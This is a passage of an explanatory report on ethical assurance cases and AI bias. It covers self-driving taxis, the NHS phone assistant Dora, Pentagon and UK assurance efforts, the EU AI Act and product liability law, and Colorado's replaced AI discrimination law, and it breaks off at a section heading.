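The case would begin with benefits. Passengers might travel more easily and cheaply, pedestrians might be safer and breathe cleaner air, and the manufacturer and operator might make money. For each benefit, the writers must establish how likely it is and how much it matters to the group concerned, and monitor whether it lasts. They need evidence because, in a line the paper quotes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

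They would then list the harms. The taxis could injure people, their cameras could invade the privacy of passers-by, and human taxi drivers could lose their work. The software could also be biased against some pedestrians if the developers trained it on images that do not represent the local population.

For autonomy, the writers would check that the service does not manipulate or mislead people, that people can consent or opt out, and that they can stop a malfunctioning taxi or get out of its way. Where individual consent is impractical, a trusted regulator might give it on people's behalf. The taxi should also take account of what matters to its passengers. Someone travelling alone at night, for example, might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party.

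In the justice argument, which brings all this together, Porter and colleagues look for any group in an unacceptable position, such as one that bears only risks. Pedestrians must therefore get something from the service, and so must taxi drivers whose jobs it threatens. A group that gains very little must receive compensation for its risks. Porter and colleagues assume that if the organisation can't correct an unacceptable position, it should not deploy the system.

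The writers also ask whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. For example, disabled people might be unable to use the taxis, or poorer residents might have to go further to find affordable transport.

Finally, a team from several disciplines meets the affected groups or their representatives. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, changing the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls called the result of this process reflective equilibrium. In the example, people might agree to the taxis if the council publishes data on air quality, the companies guarantee passengers' privacy, and taxi drivers get retraining. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the richest participants from dominating.

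Suppose the taxis cut injuries to pedestrians from 40 a year to 20, but injuries to wheelchair users, which are included in those totals, rise from one to three. A safety case based only on the totals would show a large improvement. The justice argument treats wheelchair users as a separate group. If further testing showed that the taxis recognised wheelchairs poorly and that the rise was not due to chance, wheelchair users could reasonably reject the service until the company fixed the fault.

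### A trial with an automated telephone assistant

The first trial on a real system involved Dora, an automated assistant that makes routine phone calls to patients in place of clinicians, for example after cataract surgery. Twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service had commissioned it. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the interim findings of four workshops. The team included staff of Ufonia, which makes Dora.

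There was good evidence that Dora performed well. In one study, it identified 94% of the cataract patients about whom an eye doctor had concerns, and correctly cleared 86% of the others. But these figures don't measure how the service affects people who never get a call, such as patients who speak no English. Workshop participants concluded that such patients might receive worse care. These patients might also benefit indirectly, because Dora frees up clinicians' time. In one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three or four.

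The workshops also raised a problem that an accuracy test would have missed. Hospitals choose to use Dora, and individual clinicians have little say. They can hardly intervene once calls have started, since Dora may be phoning 80 patients at once, but they might be blamed if it makes a mistake. The team borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They suggested clarifying who is responsible for what, and giving patients the option of a human call.

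The trial is good evidence that the template can help a team notice such problems, but much weaker evidence that Dora is ethically acceptable. The team found no group clearly in an unacceptable position, but this depended on assuming that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", which they also called an open question. They had not yet brought in patient representatives or a wider range of frontline clinicians. The top claim depends on whether such people could reasonably object, so a workshop without them cannot establish it.

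### Three other designs

Burr and Leslie, then at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a method called ethical assurance, in which a project team chooses its own ethical goal. Their example is an imaginary hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by their risk of getting worse. The team sets the goal of advancing health equity and considers at the outset what could prevent this. It might realise that patients with poor access to care have had fewer diagnostic tests, so their records understate how ill they are. It might then ask experts to check the data and use their findings as evidence in the assurance case.

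In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) concentrate on fairness. They tried the method on a model that predicts whether people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers selected 42,000 patient records from 476,000 and filled in missing values with averages from other patients. Suppose clinics in one poor district rarely record patients' weight, and those patients are heavier than average. Filling the gaps with the general average would make them look healthier than they are. The developers also chose model types common in diabetes research and their software's default performance measures. *Fair by design* says that a fairness case must justify these choices, but does not call them unfair.

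The paper also explains why a good fairness statistic is not enough. An employer whose software favours men could add a rule that selects one woman for every man. The numbers would look fair even if the software still judged women badly. A fairness case would therefore also include claims about who took part in the design, whether clinicians understand the predictions, and who has to monitor the tool. The paper maps out such claims as a proof of concept, not as a finished case that the diabetes model is fair.

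In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) turn the idea into a web platform. They adapt a method that safety engineers use to trace how accidents happen, and treat a loss of privacy or transparency much like an accident. The supplier of an AI system answers questions about ethical requirements and provides evidence, including data for fairness tests. An ethics validator marks each answer green or red, and a regulator then checks the result. Zhou and Chen demonstrate the platform on a system that shortlists job applicants, with requirements such as freedom from gender bias. They report no measurements of bias, so the demonstration shows how the procedure runs but not whether it catches discrimination.

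E-LENS also starts from the requirements of users, whom Zhou and Chen define as people who rely on the system to inform their decisions. For a shortlisting tool, the user is the employer. Applicants count only as members of the general public, whose goals E-LENS does not model. An employer worried only about gender might never ask whether the tool rejects older people.

The York template is better in this respect because it starts from everyone the system affects. Applying it would quickly rule out the Uyghur alert, since Uyghurs would bear only risks. But the burglar alarm is a problem here too, because burglars also bear only risks from it, and the template's users must still decide whose objections are reasonable.

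### Whether evidence can show that a distribution is just

Evidence can settle many of the factual claims in an ethical assurance case. Testers can measure how often a taxi fails to detect a wheelchair, and surveys can show whether patients like talking to Dora. But measurement cannot settle how much extra risk to wheelchair users would be fair in exchange for safer streets.

Safety claims have the same problem. A claim that an aircraft is "acceptably safe" depends on a judgement about how many deaths are acceptable, which no crash test can supply. But safety engineers often have established standards to work to. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm, invasions of privacy or discriminatory bias for this purpose, or how much of each people should tolerate. Kaas and colleagues add that the items in a case have no common scale, which makes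 it hard to weigh, for example, a patient's health against a young doctor's loss of practice in making follow-up calls.

Burr and Leslie rely on discussion where measurement cannot settle a question. They suggest that a team could defend its choice of fairness measure by showing that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after careful deliberation. That is a respectable reason to use the measure, and better than leaving the choice to a programmer. But the group's agreement does not show that the choice is just, because people can agree to an unjust arrangement. For example, patients with no other way to get a prompt appointment might accept a service that treats them badly.

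People may also refuse to agree, as Amsterdam's welfare clients did. Under the York definition, the city would then have had to decide whether their objection was reasonable, and officials who wanted the model to succeed were badly placed to judge that.

Burr and Leslie concede that any ethical assurance case is open to revision if new objections or evidence emerge. They consider this a strength because it keeps the discussion going after deployment. This concession is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof, since safety cases don't offer proof either. But it suggests a more modest top claim, such as that the organisation has worked with the people affected to find reasonable objections and has answered those it found.

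A supporter of the separable view could accept an assurance case on these terms, because the test result and the limit remain separate judgements even in the same document. In the bank's fragment, a tester can vouch for the 60 errors in 1,000 without endorsing the 10% limit, and a board or regulator can take responsibility for the limit.

### Starting from the answer

An assurance case opens with a favourable claim, and its writers then look for support for it, which can lead them to overlook dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

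Burr and Leslie acknowledge that a team may write the full argument only after it has chosen its claims and evidence, which raises the concern that it will construct a justification after the fact. They reply that the team needs to see the whole argument to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. They add that a team that starts early is more likely to find gaps while it can still fix them, and may even conclude that it should abandon the project.

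They also respond to the charge that companies could use ethical assurance as a public relations exercise. They say readers are more likely to find the weaknesses in an argument that is open to criticism than in a vague statement of principles. They answer worries about cost by saying that a low-risk project can manage with a short case, and that teams can reuse documents they already have to produce, such as impact assessments.

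The reply about openness depends on the organisation being willing to publish. Police chiefs knew for over a year that their face search software was biased before the Home Office released the results, and a well-structured but unpublished assurance case would not have helped anyone outside. A published case also needs readers with the time and skill to criticise it. Burr and Leslie warned in 2021 that automated reporting could produce huge numbers of documents and leave the public to work out what they mean. That danger has grown because a language model can now draft a plausible case in minutes.

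Some of the procedures also have no obvious way to end in a refusal. In E-LENS, the supplier keeps revising its answers until the validator and regulator are satisfied. Under the Pentagon framework by Kapusta and colleagues, developers likewise repeat the cycle of tests and improvements until the reviewers accept the top claim. This makes sense when each round improves the system, but it can also wear the reviewers down.

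Porter and colleagues would judge their template a success if it was practical, revealed issues that other methods miss and led to fairer systems. In the longer term, they hope that systems with an ethics case will be more welcome and more widely used. An ethics case that led an organisation to cancel a bad system would be at least as good a sign of success. Their rule against deploying a system that leaves a group in an unacceptable position makes cancellation possible, provided that somebody independent applies it.

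An organisation can reduce the temptation by deciding beforehand which results would make it stop. The bank's 10% limit is a real test only if the bank chose it before seeing the error rates. The bank could also pay a second team to write the strongest case against the tool, and give both cases to whoever makes the decision.

### The Pentagon's proposal for one claim

Kapusta and colleagues proposed their framework mainly because the US Department of Defense's separate reviews can miss dangers that involve more than one area. The department has thorough procedures for testing performance, safety and cybersecurity and for reviewing ethics. But a security team might check a military robot for ordinary software vulnerabilities while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, and neither might check whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by placing a specially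 designed pattern in front of its camera.

The offices also use different vocabularies. Security specialists talk about threats and exploits, safety engineers about hazards and mishaps, and lawyers and ethicists about directives and algorithmic bias. Developers may have to repeat tests or write several slightly different reports to satisfy every office. Kapusta and colleagues want to speed up the introduction of AI, so they object to this delay as well as to the gaps.

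Kapusta and colleagues propose putting the evidence from every office under one claim, which applies their definition of assurance to the system. The claim is that, within its defined scope and over its whole lifecycle, the system produces the intended outcomes and brings no unacceptable risks. The defined scope limits the claim to the uses and conditions for which the developers have evidence. The intended outcomes cover performance. Unacceptable risks can include injury, hacking, lawbreaking and discrimination, because the framework defines harm broadly. Since the claim covers the whole lifecycle, assurance lapses unless somebody keeps monitoring the system and retests it after major changes.

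Suppose a military base uses face recognition to admit staff. The security office finds that intruders can fool it with a mask, so the developers raise the threshold for a match. This keeps the intruders out, but the system now turns away far more of the base's Black staff than of its white staff. If the ethics office had finished its review the month before, it might never learn of the change. If a single assurance claim covered both security and ethics, the developers would have to check whether the security fix had created an unacceptable risk of another kind.

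The framework would leave the separate offices in place. Kapusta and colleagues expect existing reviews to continue and to supply evidence for the common case. They don't set limits for any risk, name the people who should accept the case or prescribe testing methods. Where they discuss bias as a technical challenge, they attribute it to poor or unrepresentative data, a problem they consider especially serious in areas such as targeting and intelligence. This account covers the face recognition system at the gate, but it is less helpful with a system like the Austrian job-prospects model, whose predictions may be accurate.

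The claim therefore depends heavily on what the department's leaders consider unacceptable. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave "responsible AI" a new emphasis. It says that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, and rules out models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers. It also calls for objectivity benchmarks to guide the choice of models.

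Hegseth's strategy addresses political bias in what a model tells its users, which is different from unequal error rates. A commander with no interest in diversity policy still needs to know whether the gate will recognise her soldiers. A ban on ideological tuning does not prevent a tester from measuring error rates for different ethnic groups, but a tester who expects her superiors to dismiss any such comparison as ideology may decide not to make one. Combining the reviews under one claim does not protect against that, and a separate ethics office with its own authority might do better.

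### Britain divides the work

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted the institute, which tests the most advanced AI models, to focus on the most serious security risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It left bias to other government work on fairness and assurance.

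The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the decision to exclude bias. It feared that the narrower remit would leave a range of harms to people and society without proper attention.

There is a good case for the ministers' division of labour. A specialist in biological weapons has no particular skill in measuring discrimination. Much of the discrimination that matters arises when an organisation uses a system for a particular purpose, as the hospital did when it chose patients by predicted cost. Somebody who tested the algorithm in a laboratory without knowing about the hospital's programme would have had no reason to compare its scores with patients' health. The National Physical Laboratory's work on police face searches also shows that another public body can test for bias very well.

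The critics have a stronger case when many organisations build their products on the same few models. If a language model rates identical job applications differently according to the applicant's name, every recruitment tool built on it may have the same problem. Employers would waste effort if each had to discover this separately, and often only the developer can correct it. The AI Security Institute works closely with leading developers and can test some models before their release, access that few fairness assurers have. It could share what it learns without making bias its main subject.

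The government set out its plans for assurers in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. Because the field is young and the quality of its services uneven, the government planned to bring together a consortium to help turn assurance into a profession. The consortium's tasks included developing a voluntary code of ethics and working on the skills that assurers need and the information that companies should give them.

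A code of ethics for assurers is different from an ethical review of an AI system. Such a code would typically require assurers to be honest and competent and to avoid conflicts of interest. An assurer could follow it perfectly while checking only whether the bank's tool is 95% accurate, if that was all the bank had asked for.

A code could still help with the weaknesses of ethical assurance cases. It could require assurers to state which groups they did not test, to record who chose the limits on error, and to report unfavourable results as prominently as favourable ones. Because the code would be voluntary, a company that wanted a favourable report could look for an assurer who had not signed it. The code would therefore have most effect if public bodies and other large customers hired only assurers who had signed it.

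## Two European product laws that treat discrimination differently

Britain's planned code for assurers is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding product safety law. It will require developers of certain systems to look for bias before they sell them. In the same year, the EU revised its law on compensation for defective products. That law now covers software, but people cannot claim under it for discrimination alone.

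A hypothetical hiring tool shows how the two laws differ. A company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software learned from employers' past hires, who were mostly young, so it gives lower scores to qualifications that were common thirty years ago, although its input doesn't include age. An employer receives 200 applications from people under 50 and 200 from older people, and 100 people in each group could do the job. The software recommends 80 of the capable younger applicants and 50 of the capable older ones, so it wrongly rejects 20% and 50% of them respectively.

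### Discrimination as a product risk

Most of the AI Act's rules on bias apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Others appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as software that ranks job applicants normally does.

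Under Article 9 of the Act (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026), the developer must keep identifying and acting on the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" for as long as the system is in use. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so the developer has to treat the unfair rejection of older applicants as a product risk, much as a machine maker treats the risk of a crushed hand.

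The developer must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", and must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The company therefore could not wait for the results before deciding whether a gap of 30 percentage points was tolerable. But Article 9 sets no maximum gap, so the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, and does not address whether employers should let software rank people at all.

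The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of a system to examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people it will be used on, and an employer's data may not be if it hired few older people. Developers must also consider their assumptions about what the data measure. Doing this properly for the American hospital algorithm would have meant asking whether cost was a good measure of illness. The hiring company should likewise ask whether being hired in the past shows that someone was good at the job.

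A developer who wants to check for racial bias needs data on race, which European data protection law restricts. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data under strict safeguards, but only if no alternative would work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require any of them to check for bias. Age is not a specially protected category of data, so the hiring company does not need this permission to compare older and younger applicants.

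Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, under Article 13, its performance for particular groups where appropriate. Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. For example, if the hiring tool keeps learning from employers' decisions, each older person it rejects becomes further evidence that employers do not hire older people.

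The Act thus makes freedom from serious bias a condition of selling a high-risk system, which seems to write the inseparable view into law. Ferrario (2026) supports this reading in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. He argues that the Act's assessment before sale fixes a system's intended purpose and the requirements for its "appropriate functioning", which on his account can include fairness. However, Article 9 requires testing to ensure both that a system performs consistently for its purpose and that it meets the Act's requirements. A supporter of the separable view can point out that a system could pass the first condition and fail the second. Lawmakers could require both without deciding whether a biased system "works".

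### Who checks the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The company that makes the hiring tool carries out this assessment itself. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

New York's law requires an independent auditor, but the auditor calculates little more than selection rates. The AI Act requires vendors to answer much better questions, but lets vendors of hiring tools do so unsupervised. Authorities can inspect the vendor's documents later and impose fines. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain these documents through market surveillance authorities. A vendor that records a 50% error rate for older applicants may therefore be producing evidence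 for a discrimination case, which helps applicants but gives the vendor a reason to test less thoroughly.

Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an ethical review, because the assessment covers one organisation's use of a system rather than the product in general. A city council would have to do this assessment for the hiring tool, but a supermarket would not, although its applicants face the same errors.

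### Uses that are illegal however well they work

Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use it to predict solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime. Lawmakers made the ethical judgement about these uses in advance, and test results cannot change it, so even a flawless emotion detector would be illegal in an ordinary office.

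The Act also bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, such as images of faces. This seems to cover the Uyghur alert, but the ban does not extend to "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", so it might not apply to a European police force with a similar alert. The force would still have to comply with other laws against discrimination.

One ban added by the 2026 amendments depends partly on how well a system's safeguards work. It prohibits systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a general image generator was not designed for this but can readily be made to do it, selling it is illegal only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Testers can help establish whether the product is legal by trying to get around its safeguards.

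### When the rules apply

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed them by sixteen months.

| Rules | Application |
|---|---|
| The original bans in Article 5 | From 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | From 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | From 2 December 2027 |
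| Requirements for AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

If the company first sells its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives the company a reason to release the tool early, and perhaps to leave the bias alone, since a thorough correction might count as a significant change. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

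### What makes a product defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

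Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, fitness for use is not the test. Of Floridi and colleagues' two cameras, the one that took good pictures but could burn the photographer would be defective, while the one with the jammed shutter would be useless but not defective. The legal idea of a defect is thus closer to misfunction than to dysfunction. Products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, are an exception, because failing at that task makes them unsafe.

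Better alternatives also matter less under the directive than they do for Floridi and colleagues. They count an avoidable side effect as a malfunction partly because comparable products do not have it. Under the directive, a court may not find a product defective solely because a better one exists.

The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. According to Recital 24, in the preamble, other types of damage, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely economic losses, should not lead to liability "by themselves". A recital does not create rules of its own, but the binding Article 6 limits compensation to the types of damage it lists, and discrimination is not among them.

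Suppose the hiring tool goes on sale in January 2028 and wrongly rejects a capable woman of 55. She has lost a chance at a job, which is an economic loss, and may have suffered discrimination. She cannot claim compensation from the software company under the directive, even if the company ignored the AI Act and knew about the bias.

Her position might change if the rejection caused diagnosed depression, because the directive covers psychological harm. She would still have to show that the product was unsafe, but courts must presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Her lawyer could argue that the AI Act's rules on bias are such requirements. The company would reply that the rules protect equal treatment, not mental health, and it is hard to predict which side would win.

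Unequal errors can lead to liability more easily when they cause physical injury, which the hiring tool's errors do not. Software that examines photographs of moles might make the same kind of mistake, missing 5% of cancers on light skin and 25% on dark skin. If it wrongly reassures a patient with dark skin and her cancer spreads, she has suffered a personal injury. Her lawyer could use the difference in error rates as evidence that the software was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If the technology made a defect excessively difficult to prove, she would need to show only that one was likely.

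There is a reasonable case for leaving discrimination out of this law. Liability without fault is a heavy burden, and discrimination law allows employers to justify some unequal effects, a defence that does not fit easily into a test of whether a product is safe. The directive also leaves claims under other laws intact, but those claims will usually be against the employer, who may not know how the software works. The company that built the software is best able to correct it, but may have to pay only if the employer can recover the money under their contract.

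### Why a fairness measure cannot show what is lawful

The rejected woman's best claim is therefore under discrimination law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains how such a claim works. A court asks whether the employer discriminated directly, by using a protected characteristic, or indirectly. It also asks whether EU law protects that characteristic in the area concerned. If the claimant presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In indirect discrimination cases, the employer can also argue that its method was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

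The hiring tool does not use age, so this would probably be indirect discrimination. Error rates of 20% and 50% would be strong evidence of a disadvantage. The employer would find it hard to argue that rejecting half of the capable older applicants was necessary to recruit capable people.

But no general rule sets the size at which a gap becomes unlawful. Weerts and colleagues write that developers who ask what value a fairness measure must have to comply with the law will mostly be told some version of "it depends". One reason is that protection varies by area. The EU's equality directives cover age in employment, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin in the sale of goods and services. An online shop that made worse offers to older customers could produce the same gap as the hiring tool without breaching those directives.

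Another reason is that an employer's justification matters. In *Wolf* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a maximum recruitment age of 30 for certain firefighters in Germany, because the work was physically demanding and few people over 45 could do it. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected the same limit for local police in the Spanish city of Oviedo, partly because fitness tests could identify suitable recruits without excluding everyone over 30. Both employers had a selection rate of zero for older applicants, but the court reached different conclusions because the jobs were not the same.

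A fairness measure can also reveal unequal treatment that the law does not recognise. Weerts and colleagues note that EU equality directives do not protect people on low incomes, and that the court has not explicitly recognised discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. In *Parris*, it held that a claimant who could not prove discrimination by age or sexual orientation alone could not establish discrimination by the two combined. A tester who finds a high error rate for older gay men may therefore have found serious unfairness that is not clearly unlawful.

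Article 10 of the AI Act requires the developer to look for bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but whether a disadvantage is unlawful depends partly on the reasons of employers who have not yet bought the software. The developer can measure error rates by age, sex and other characteristics, correct what it can, and pass the results to customers, but it cannot certify that every customer's use will be lawful.

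### Whether technical standards can decide questions of rights

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. These are technical documents that two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing through a joint committee at the Commission's request. Developers do not have to follow the standards, but if they do, authorities will presume that they meet the requirements the standards cover. A standard on bias could therefore affect job applicants more than the Act's general wording does.

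Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies, where companies have far more resources than consumer groups, would do much of the real rule-making, and that the European Parliament cannot veto the result. This matters because somebody has to decide how much unequal error is acceptable, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that for older job seekers.

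Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt developed the criticism in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They argue that if standards bodies answered hard moral questions, the answers would lack democratic legitimacy. If the bodies instead included only what everyone already agreed on, the standards would be vague, and developers would decide what fairness requires. The three researchers prefer standards that specify minimum tests, documents and public reports, so that people with a legitimate say in how a system is used can make the moral decisions with good information.

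Standard-setters can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a standard can improve the evidence without deciding what is just. For example, it can specify how many older applicants a test needs or how to report uncertainty. Article 10 mostly requires good practice. Davenport, who convenes one of JTC21's working groups, quotes the article's list of tasks in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The tasks include examining data for bias and stating what the data are supposed to measure, and none of them requires a committee to set a lawful error rate. The Commission also asked the standards bodies to draw on expertise in fundamental rights and to involve civil society. Following a standard does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim.

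This answer works best for standards on measurement, and it fits what Laux and colleagues recommend. It works less well for Article 9, which requires somebody to judge the remaining risk acceptable. If the standard sets a maximum gap, the committee has made a moral choice, partly about which fairness measure to use when measures conflict, as they did in Amsterdam. If the standard sets no maximum, the company that makes the hiring system chooses alone and then assesses its own product. Publishing the results would at least let others object, but under the Act most of the detailed evidence goes to employers and authorities, not to applicants.

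The standards are also late. The Commission originally asked for them by the end of April 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union cited their delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The requirements for hiring tools will now apply from 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready. Without the standards, the company would have to decide for itself how to test for bias and what remaining risk to accept, and could not rely on a presumption that it had complied.

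## Colorado's discrimination law and the charge that fairness makes AI untruthful

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. The EU only postponed its AI Act's rules for hiring tools, but Colorado replaced its law before anybody had enforced it. Many opponents had complained about the cost, but the federal government and the AI company xAI also argued that a law against unequal results forces AI systems to give false outputs. If they are right, developers can make a system fair only by making it work less well.

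### A duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. It defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of such a system that results in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as age, race or sex. The word "impact" extended the definition to unintended disadvantages.

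Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, depends on what a careful company would do in the same position. Organisations that used the systems had to adopt a risk management policy and carry out impact assessments. Each violation could cost $20,000.

If the company whose hiring tool rejects half of the capable older applicants had sold it in Colorado, it would have had to look for age bias, take reasonable steps to reduce it and warn employers about the risk, because a careful developer would expect such bias in software that learned from a young workforce. The act did not require the tool to recommend equal numbers of older and younger people.

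The definition exempted efforts to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An employer could, for example, use AI to find more women to invite to apply. This exemption became one of the opponents' main targets.

### The lawsuit and the repeal

Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act, and legislators later delayed its start until 30 June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump singled it out in an executive order on state AI laws. He wrote that Colorado's ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment of protected groups or unequal effects on them. He also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

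xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its lawyers argued that the act compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and itself discriminated by favouring efforts to increase diversity. They also accused the state of making developers distort their models to output "progressive ideology instead of the truth".

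The federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting "discriminatory algorithms designed to advance 'diversity'". That description is too broad, because the exemption covered only widening the pool of applicants, not choosing among them. But a critic could fairly reply that widening the pool by race still treats people differently by race.

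xAI's complaint contains two descriptions of AI that are hard to reconcile. In one, Grok answers only to evidence and reason. In the other, which supports the free speech claim, developers make "important value judgments at every stage", from choosing the training data to setting the final guardrails. If the second description is right, Colorado was not adding values to a neutral machine. xAI could reply that putting truth first is its own value judgement and that the state has no business overriding it. That is a serious argument about free speech, but it doesn't show that the act would make a model's answers false.

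No court had ruled on whether these arguments were right by the time the legislature acted. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says Weiser himself decided not to enforce the act. Polis signed its replacement on 14 May.

### What the new law keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

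| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Internal checks | Users need a risk policy and impact assessments | Neither required |
| What developers tell customers | Includes how they evaluated and reduced the risk of discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and instructions |
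| People the decision affects | Notice, an explanation, correction of data and human review | Broadly the same, with human review only where "commercially reasonable" |

The new act gives developers less reason to look for bias. They must disclose known limitations, but a company that has never compared its error rates by age has no known gap to disclose. In *Bridges*, by contrast, a British court required a police force to find out whether its software was biased.

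The right to correct data is also narrow. An older applicant could correct a wrong date in her employment history, but the act does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the mistake is the low score, she has to rely on the human reviewer, who must have the authority to overrule the system, must look at the original evidence and must not simply defer to the score.

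Most of these rules would not apply to several of the systems in earlier sections. The act excludes fraud prevention, including identity verification, so the bank could use its document checker without giving customers any of these notices. It also exempts most health care organisations except when they make decisions about employment, so it would not cover the hospital algorithm.

The new act is firmer on liability. People can sue both developers and users under the state's existing discrimination laws, and a court must divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as the developer intended. The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor cannot pass the cost of its own biased design on to employers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

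Weiser must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His department published a draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, where business groups asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this statement was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's lawsuit was still open in October. The suit could still delay the new act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado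 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Why removing a real difference can break a model

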